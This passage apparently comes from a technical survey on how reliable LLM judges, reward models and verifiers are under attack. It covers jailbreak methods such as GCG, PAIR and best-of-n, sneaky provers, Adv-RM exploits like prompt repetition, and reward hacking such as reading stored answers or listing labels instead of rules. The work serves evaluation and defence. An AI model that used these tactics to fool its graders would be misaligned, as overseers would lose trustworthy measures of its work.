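Another attacker saw the judge's score after each of four revisions and tried to raise it. The score fell from 0.679 to 0.567, and the code's true quality fell from 0.878 to 0.733. Keeping the first draft would have given a higher score, so this search was too weak to show much about the judge.

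Choosing among honest attempts worked far better than using the instructed attacker. From 32 ordinary samples per problem, the researchers picked the one that the weaker judge overrated most. The judge's scores for these picks exceeded their true quality by 0.527 on average. On 13% of the problems, they found a program that scored at least 0.8 with the judge and at most 0.2 on the tests. The comparison is uneven because picking the most overrated sample requires the test results, which a real attacker may not have. But it shows that some of the ordinary samples were badly overrated.

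The weaker judge also chose less well when it had more samples to choose from. The program it picked had 83.5% of the quality of the best one available with two samples, but 72.9% with 32. The stronger judge's fall from 85.5% to 82.1% could be due to chance.

These results exclude every problem on which all the samples had the same true score, which removed half of one benchmark and 89% of the other. Most of the excluded problems were probably too easy, but the rule also removes any problem on which every sample failed completely and the judge should reject them all.

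Two of the criteria fixed in advance were unsound. One assumed that the judges would overrate the attacker's code. The judges underrated it, so a treatment that made them harsher still counted as a success. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that such criteria should use the size of the error regardless of its direction. The other criterion compared the last point on a curve with the highest of 13 noisy points, which detects a "decline" even when the true curve never falls.

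### Judges of jailbreaks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges that decide whether a jailbreak worked. A positive verdict here means the judge labeled an output harmful, so a false positive is a harmless output that makes an attack look successful.

The researchers drew 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and ran five attacks on four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters:

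- asking directly, with repeated sampling
- GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request
- GCG-REINFORCE, which also uses a judge's verdicts to guide that search
- best-of-n, which makes small random changes to the request, up to 10,000 times
- PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request.

StrongREJECT, an existing judge, scored all the outputs from 0 to 1, and people labelled only outputs that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs, and workers hired through Labelbox labelled 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The workers first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The labels ran from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful.

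People rated 1,437 of the outputs harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%). The harmless ones were false positives for StrongREJECT. The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They used a subset of 2,746 outputs in which half the outputs for each combination of attack and model were harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

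Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless wouldn't have solved the problem. Wang measured judge quality with AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.50. JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack.

Agreement among the four judges did not guarantee accuracy either. On several of the 100 requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. On outputs that all the other judges got wrong, three of the judges had accuracies between 17% and 30%, compared with 51% to 59% overall. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy on these outputs would have been the same as their overall accuracy.

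### What "near chance" means here

These accuracies cover only outputs that got a positive verdict from StrongREJECT. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are plain refusals and 100 get a positive verdict. A judge that correctly classifies all the refusals and 55 of the other 100 outputs has 95.5% accuracy overall, but 55% on the outputs that people would label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures only the second kind of accuracy. It also can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs without a positive verdict.

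The design also penalises any judge that resembles StrongREJECT. An exact copy would classify every labelled output as harmful, so it would have 50% accuracy on the balanced set however accurate it was on other outputs. The selection probably lowers AUROC too, since it removes the outputs that are easiest to rank.

Some of the apparent errors may reflect different definitions of harm. Under the labelling rules, an output was harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A judge that looks for usable information would disagree with some of those labels.

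The findings therefore show that these judges are unreliable on outputs that another judge has already called harmful, but not that they guess at random on everything they read. Outputs called harmful matter a great deal, because an evaluator who relies on one judge counts each of them as a successful attack.

The paper also offers an easier benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, where their average accuracy is 70%. Comparisons between attacks are more trustworthy on these requests, but the judges themselves are no better, and an evaluator who uses this subset has to limit the conclusions to it.

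### Multiplying by precision

The paper corrects an attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of positive verdicts that are correct. In one comparison of attacks, best-of-n had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate.

If a judge marks 80 of 100 requests as successful attacks and its precision is 25%, the corrected figure is 20. This calculation assumes one positive verdict per request. Suppose instead the attack produced five outputs with positive verdicts for each of the 80 requests, and each output independently had a 25% chance of being harmful. At least one output would then be harmful for 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of those requests, which is about 61. If the five outputs for a request were always all harmful or all harmless, the corrected figure would still be 20. The paper recommends collecting several positive outputs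 per request, since a single one is weak evidence that the attack worked.

Precision also depends on how common harmful outputs are. A judge that flags 60% of harmful outputs and 50% of harmless ones has a precision of 55% on a balanced set, but only 25% on a set where 22% of outputs are harmful. The evaluator therefore has to measure precision on outputs from the same attack, model and budget used to measure the success rate. Even then, the correction removes false successes but doesn't add the harmful outputs that the judge missed.

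A fuller correction uses both of the judge's error rates:

true share correct = (share accepted − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The formula works only if the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates still hold for the outputs under test, and selection or training can change them. Suppose a judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 25% on clean data. After a policy is trained against it, 20% of the policy's answers are correct, and the judge still accepts 90% of those but now accepts 50% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% of all answers. With the clean rates, the formula gives (0.58 − 0.25) / 0.65, or 51% correct, more than twice the true 20%.

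Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure without any attacker. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction that applied the same error rates to both models put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. A different estimator, which used separate labelled answers for each model, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead. The safest course for an adversarial test is to label the attack's own outputs.

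### Intervals by question

Answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so 50 answers to one question provide less information than one answer to each of 50 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that treating all the answers as independent gives the wrong standard error.

Suppose an attacker submits 50 wrong answers to each of 500 questions, and the judge accepts 500 of the 25,000, or 2%. The pooled formula gives a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 25,000), or 0.09 percentage points, and a 95% interval from 1.8% to 2.2%. But suppose all the acceptances fall on 50 of the questions, where the judge accepts about 20% of wrong answers. The evaluator should then calculate the acceptance rate for each question and divide the standard deviation of those 500 rates by √500. This gives a standard error of 0.28 points, about three times as large, and an interval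 from 1.5% to 2.5%.

When questions have different numbers of answers, Miller gives a general formula:

(clustered error)² = (pooled error)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the total number of answers, s is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and s̄ is the average of s. The sum covers every ordered pair of different answers to the same question. It is large when those answers tend to be accepted or rejected together, and close to zero when they are independent. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, grouping by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does these calculations from a table of individual results.

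Adversarial accuracy already has one result per question. In the earlier example, the judge withstood all 50 tries on 455 of the 500 questions, so the standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 500), or 1.3 points. Only adding questions would make the confidence interval much narrower, since grading more answers per question would test a larger attack budget instead.

These formulas rely on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation is also inaccurate when the error rate is very low. If the sample contains no errors, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean complete certainty.

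### After zero failures

If a judge accepts none of N independent tries, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its acceptance rate is below about 3/N. For 500 questions with one try each, the limit is about 0.6%. The same calculation was used earlier for the judge that rejected one opener on all 1,000 questions.

N has to count independent tries, and answers to the same question are not independent. Suppose a test uses 50 answers to each of 500 questions, and the judge accepts every wrong answer to one rare type of question, which makes up 0.5% of the total. A random sample of 500 questions has an 8% chance of containing none of that type. In that case, using N = 25,000 would give a limit of 3/25,000, or 0.012%, and the true false-positive rate would be about 40 times that.

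Even a valid limit gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If the judge's acceptance rate on some question were exactly 3/N, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of another N independent tries would succeed. A judge that has accepted none of 1,000 random tries could therefore easily accept one of the next 1,000.

The limit applies only to new answers drawn in the same way as the tested ones, so it doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts to the judge's verdicts. That attacker draws from a different distribution, in which wrong answers that the judge accepts may be common. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial data in which an adversary reliably found errors in a model that misclassified fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault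 that occurs once in a billion.

Confidence intervals have the same limitation. An interval around 91% describes how much the result might vary with the same attacker and different questions of the same kind. It doesn't account for a better attacker or for errors in the labels.

### A model report

The table shows results from an invented test of a school maths judge. The false-positive rate at a given budget is the share of questions on which the judge accepted at least one of the wrong answers tried within that budget. The brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals, which remain sensible when a rate is close to zero. Several entries follow Fiedler's checklist, in which evaluators state whether they corrected the figures and what kind of uncertainty the intervals cover.

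| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Named model and version, with its full prompt; sees no correct answer; cut-off fixed before the test |
| Questions | 500, drawn at random from a larger private set |
| Permitted inputs | Any text of up to 1,000 words that ends in a number |
| Ground truth | Answer key; two people rechecked every apparent false acceptance and 200 other accepted answers |
| Attacker | A small language model that sees each verdict and revises its answer |
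| Budget | Up to 50 wrong answers per question |
| True-positive rate | 460 of 500, or 92.0% (89.3% to 94.1%), with one ordinary correct answer per question |
| False-positive rate, 1 try | 12 of 500, or 2.4% (1.4% to 4.1%) |
| False-positive rate, 10 tries | 31 of 500, or 6.2% (4.4% to 8.7%) |
| False-positive rate, 50 tries | 45 of 500, or 9.0% (6.8% to 11.8%) |
| Adversarial accuracy, 50 tries | 91.0%, an upper bound for stronger attackers |
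| Corrections | None; all figures are direct counts |
| What the intervals cover | The choice of questions, but not label errors or the attacker's strength |
| Checks on the attack | Found a planted weakness on 96 of 100 questions, where random sampling would find it on about 92; accuracy was still falling at 50 tries |
| Not tested | Training a policy against the judge; more than 50 tries; attackers with access to the judge's weights; proofs and other answers without a final number |

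## Retraining the judge and testing it again

An evaluator who has found wrong answers that the judge accepts can use them to train a better judge. The work is a loop of four steps:

1. Collect wrong outputs that the judge accepted, using several kinds of attack.
2. Establish the correct verdict on each one, and add correct outputs that look similar.
3. Retrain the judge on these examples together with its earlier training data.
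4. Attack the new judge from scratch, and include at least one method that supplied no training examples.

### What goes wrong at each step

A search that has found one weakness tends to return many examples of it, so retraining on a thousand accepted answers may improve the judge very little. Using a small collection can also lead to overfitting. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes tuning a code-quality judge's instructions on 15 software directories until its scores matched the reference scores 80% of the time. With the same instructions, the scores matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 directories.

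Wrong labels do more harm in training than in measurement, because the model learns from them. Wahi ran an automatic loop that rewrote the instructions of a contract-checking model. A software fault had labelled a contract without its required tax clauses as compliant. The model correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the loop counted this as an error and deleted the tax rules from the instructions in its next revision.

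In the third step, a judge can appear to improve just by rejecting more answers. Suppose the old judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of the attacker's wrong ones, and the retrained judge accepts 60% and 10%. The false-positive rate has fallen by two thirds. But if the old judge gives scores, the evaluator can raise its cut-off until it also accepts only 60% of correct answers. If the old judge then accepts 10% of the wrong ones, raising the cut-off works as well as retraining. The evaluator should therefore compare the two judges' false-positive rates at the same true-positive rate.

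This fault is common in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models wrote to check solutions. It covers 222 tasks and has 4,993 hidden cases, which include attacks and unusual but valid solutions. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every case. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They also cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so the true-positive rate needs to be measured separately on hard questions.

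Retesting the judge on only the old attacks is not enough, since it may have memorised them. Old samples from the policy can also give misleading results. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a reference-free verifier went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. They also found that researchers had tested most proposed repairs against only one kind of error.

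### Whether robustness carries over to new attacks

Early research on images suggests that retraining may not protect a judge from new adversarial examples. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, from 2019, describes an image generator trained to draw digits that fool one particular classifier. Its developers then tried to defend the classifier by retraining it. In each round, they tuned a fresh copy of the generator against the current classifier, added 80,000 of its pictures to the training data, and continued training the classifier until it got almost all of them right. In the first few rounds, each newly tuned generator learned to fool the classifier with more than 80% of its pictures, and this was still true thirty rounds later.

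The classifier had probably become robust to the earlier kinds of picture, but the generator could always produce new kinds. Nobody relabelled the pictures from these rounds, so the true success rate may be lower than 80%. In a separate test on a certified classifier, people saw the intended digit in about 80% of the pictures.

Newer results show that robustness can fail to transfer even between closely related attacks. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), researchers retrained five deepfake detectors (classifiers that distinguish real images from fabricated ones) on one attack and tested them on others. The attacks included FGSM, which changes the pixels in a single step along the classifier's gradient; PGD, which takes many small steps; and FPBA.

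| Attack used in retraining | Success of PGD | Success of FGSM | Success of FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01% to 0.3% | 7% to 43% | 11% to 38% |
| FGSM | 8% to 72% | 0.05% to 1.4% | 25% to 69% |

Every one of these detectors would have seemed almost unbreakable to an evaluator who tested it only with the attack used in training. Training on a mix of attacks helped most detectors, but some remained vulnerable, and the researchers suspect that too much variety can harm training.

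*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) also found that training against MalGuise, which searches for ways to alter a malicious program, gave no protection against PGD, a very different attack. Training against PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise either. The paper concludes that robustness is a property of the model and the threat together.

The model used to build the attack also affects the result. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), robustly trained image classifiers kept 48% accuracy against attacks built on ordinary classifiers, compared with 33% for ordinary targets, but they were much more vulnerable to attacks built on other robust classifiers. Reusing attacks built on the old judge may therefore overstate the retrained judge's robustness.

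Some results are more encouraging. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier on adversarial images within a set perceptual distance of the originals, and it kept some accuracy against five kinds of change absent from its training. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) reports 80% to 93% accuracy against attacks built on four networks that were not used to train the defence. But those attackers made only small pixel changes and had no access to the defended classifier's parameters.

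The evaluator should hold out a whole attack method, not just some examples from each method. If the training data consists of planted errors and empty answers, the final test can use best-of-n selection or policy training. Without a held-out method, the test may be too similar to the training data. For instance, the openers used to test the Master-RM judges closely resembled the truncated solutions in their training data.

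### Training a reward model on its own mistakes

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the whole loop with a method called Adv-RM. They trained a policy to find responses that one reward model overrates, using a second reward model to detect the overrating. Let R₁ be the score from the model under attack, R₂ the score from the second model, and T(x) the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary responses to prompt x. The attacking policy earns

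R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x)

and a much lower reward if the response misses the threshold. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1.5 with the first model and −2 with the second earns 21.5, while one that scores 1.5 with both earns −13.5. The large weight matters because two models can also disagree about how good a good response is. In one experiment, weighting the two models equally cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

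The attack worked on three leading reward models of the time. The table shows how often it succeeded according to people and two language models.

| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | A weakness it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle |
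| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | High scores for text without punctuation |

Llama 405B missed most of the successful attacks on the 70B model, perhaps because both come from the Llama family. Responses that fooled one reward model had little or no effect on the others.

To retrain a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one and labelled the ordinary one as better. No one checked these labels. They kept only responses on which the two models disagreed unusually sharply, added about 1,000 pairs to the original data and trained a new model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the resulting policies worse, probably because the adversarial responses were too similar.

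Repeating the same attack is a weak test, but they also used the retrained reward model to train an ordinary policy. This attack is partly independent because the policy is trained to score highly on one reward model, with no second model to guide it. The policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. This is based on grades that two language models and another reward model gave to responses to 128 new prompts.

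Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the retrained model hadn't lost its ability to rank ordinary responses. But RewardBench compares pairs of responses, so it can't detect whether retraining lowered all the scores equally. That would matter if the judge used a fixed cut-off.

The method took 672 GPU-hours, about three times the 224 that ordinary training took. It also can't find bad responses that both reward models overrate, a weakness it shares with panels of judges.

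### Training provers and a verifier together

Prover-verifier training makes the loop part of the policy's own training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used it at OpenAI on school maths problems with known answers. A large language model played two roles, depending on its prompt. As the helpful prover it tried to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover it tried to write convincing wrong ones. The verifier was a smaller model that scored solutions without seeing the answer key. Each round had three stages:

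1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in both roles against this fixed verifier, on a separate set of problems.
3. They stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and added the new solutions to the verifier's training data.

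Both models then restarted from their original weights, so only the verifier's data changed between rounds.

The most effective reward depended on both whether a solution was correct and how it scored relative to the group's average. For example, the sneaky prover might write four solutions to a problem that score 2, 1, −1 and −2 relative to that average. If the first is wrong, it earns 2. If the second is correct, it earns −1, because the sneaky prover was supposed to get the answer wrong. The last two earn −1 whether or not they are correct, because they scored below average. The helpful prover's reward works the same way, except that it is supposed to get the answer right.

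To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards, one of which counted only the verifier's score. These attackers needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, none of them succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers that had used a hundredth of the prover's training computation. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the last rounds. Kirchner and colleagues describe these tests as far from complete.

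Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

A different reward, which always put correctness before persuasiveness, gave less consistent progress. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers had developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths. The same problem can arise in any retraining loop if all its wrong examples come from one attacker, so the second step should add correct answers in a style similar to the attacker's.

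People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as the rounds progressed, but the sneaky prover's work less accurately. The sneaky prover result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, labelling becomes harder as the judge improves, because the wrong answers the judge still accepts contain subtler mistakes.

### Separating the solution from its explanation

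The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid it by using separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. They first train a solver to get correct answers, then freeze it. A translator then rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and in its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

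Their theorem concerns an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its scoring first and the translators respond in the best possible way. A verifier and translators are at such an equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier gives full marks to every correct translation by the faithful translator.
- The verifier gives zero to every possible wrong solution.

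The last condition is the soundness property from interactive proofs. A perfect verifier would make no errors, so the verifier at equilibrium must also make none on the solutions it receives. If it gave some other wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky translator could earn more by submitting that solution, so its current strategy would not be the best response that equilibrium requires.

The argument assumes that the verifier could be perfect and that the translators can produce any text and always find the best one. It also counts any solution with the right final answer as correct.

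Kim and Lee tested the method with small, old models: a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as verifier. They report two rounds.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 new maths problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 2 | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the near-identical accuracy is unsurprising. The ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

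The experiments also departed from the theorem's assumption that the faithful translator always earns more for being more convincing, because a convincing translation of a wrong answer lost reward. This penalty is sensible if the aim is to avoid deceiving the verifier, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

The theorem also does not cover training that stops early. Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the original game and say that their training can find only an approximate local equilibrium. Neither theorem limits the number of false acceptances when the models are only close to equilibrium. Suppose a verifier correctly scores every solution it has seen but gives full marks to any answer containing a phrase that the sneaky prover writes once in a million answers. At a true equilibrium, the prover would already be using that phrase, but a training run that samples 100,000 answers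 has only about a 10% chance of producing it. If such a run fails to fool the verifier, the evaluator has measured adversarial accuracy against one attacker with one budget, as in any other test.

Zhang and colleagues point to self-proving models as an alternative. In these models, people write the verifier as a fixed procedure and only the prover learns. The verifier can then be sound against every prover, but only for questions that such a procedure can check.

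### Updating a judge from ordinary feedback

Developers can also retrain a judge periodically on verdicts that people have checked, without running attacks. Xu and colleagues developed VERA, a method for doing this. It compares the judge's internal activations just before each verdict with those from earlier verdicts of the same kind, such as "the first response is better". If the new activations look more like those behind past errors than those behind correct verdicts, VERA treats the new verdict as unreliable.

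The method uses this estimate to correct the judge more strongly on errors that looked unreliable. It also saves examples where the estimate was badly wrong, such as a mistake that looked reliable, and includes them in later updates so that the judge doesn't forget them.

Xu and colleagues updated two judges on 31,340 comparisons of chatbot responses, in five batches. On three benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points higher than it did with the better of two other training methods, a much smaller gain than on LLMBar's misleading pairs. Neither the training data nor the test data came from a search for responses that fool the judge, so these gains may not carry over to a policy trained to fool it.

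The updates also made the 8-billion-parameter judge much less accurate on safety questions. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, its safety accuracy fell from 81.4% to 50.4%. It improved in the other five categories, so its average over all six fell only from 66.9% to 65.2%. Many of the new errors involved questions where the best response was a refusal.

A further update on 900 examples restored most of the lost accuracy. On safety questions kept out of that update, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 86.9% when VERA chose the examples and to 80.6% when the researchers chose them at random, so most of the gain came from the extra training rather than from VERA's selection. The examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions, which probably made the accuracy easier to recover. Accuracy on ordinary preference comparisons fell by about one point. Anyone who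 retrains a judge therefore has reason to check each category separately after every update.

### Giving mechanical checks the final word

Wahi proposes taking the final decision away from the LLM judge, after spending several months running loops in which language models rewrote other models' instructions. In an early version, one revision replaced a judge's entire grading guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the software silently recorded a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. Those scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real grades were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken version.

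In the later design, called PROCTOR, an LLM reviewer still reads each proposed change, but software can reject changes the reviewer has approved, and the reviewer can't override a rejection. The software limits the size of each change, checks that the output format still works, and looks for instructions that would let the model read files it shouldn't see. It then reruns the tests and reverses any change that lowers the pass rate.

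Over about 50 rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes or results. In six of those cases, the reviewer had approved a change that made performance worse, once lowering a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Another check uses test cases that no system can pass without cheating. Models that had found stored answers scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test, including one such impossible case. Without access to the files containing those answers, the same system scored 68.1%.

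Mechanical checks are most useful for properties with exact definitions, such as whether a program runs or a quotation appears in its source. Persuasive writing doesn't affect them, but they can measure the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where models were supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether their output labelled the examples correctly. One trained model listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

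Adding a mechanical check that can reject answers can't increase the false-positive rate, because an answer must now pass both the check and the judge. But it may not reduce that rate enough to stop an attacker who can try many answers. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and an independent check removes half of those. An attacker with 50 independent tries then succeeds on 92% of questions, compared with 99% before. If the check looks only at format, it won't remove any wrong answers from an attacker who writes them all in the right format.

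For essays, advice and most arguments, the important qualities have no exact test. Wahi lists three kinds of failure that have no mechanical remedy. In one, a judge treated a stray punctuation mark as more serious than an illegal three-year contract term. In another, it rejected a correct explanation because the wording differed from the reference. PROCTOR itself depends on an LLM judge for its two tests of free-form contract work. The rule that reverses a harmful change is mechanical, but it uses a pass rate that comes from that judge. A change that fools the judge can therefore raise the pass rate and avoid being reversed.
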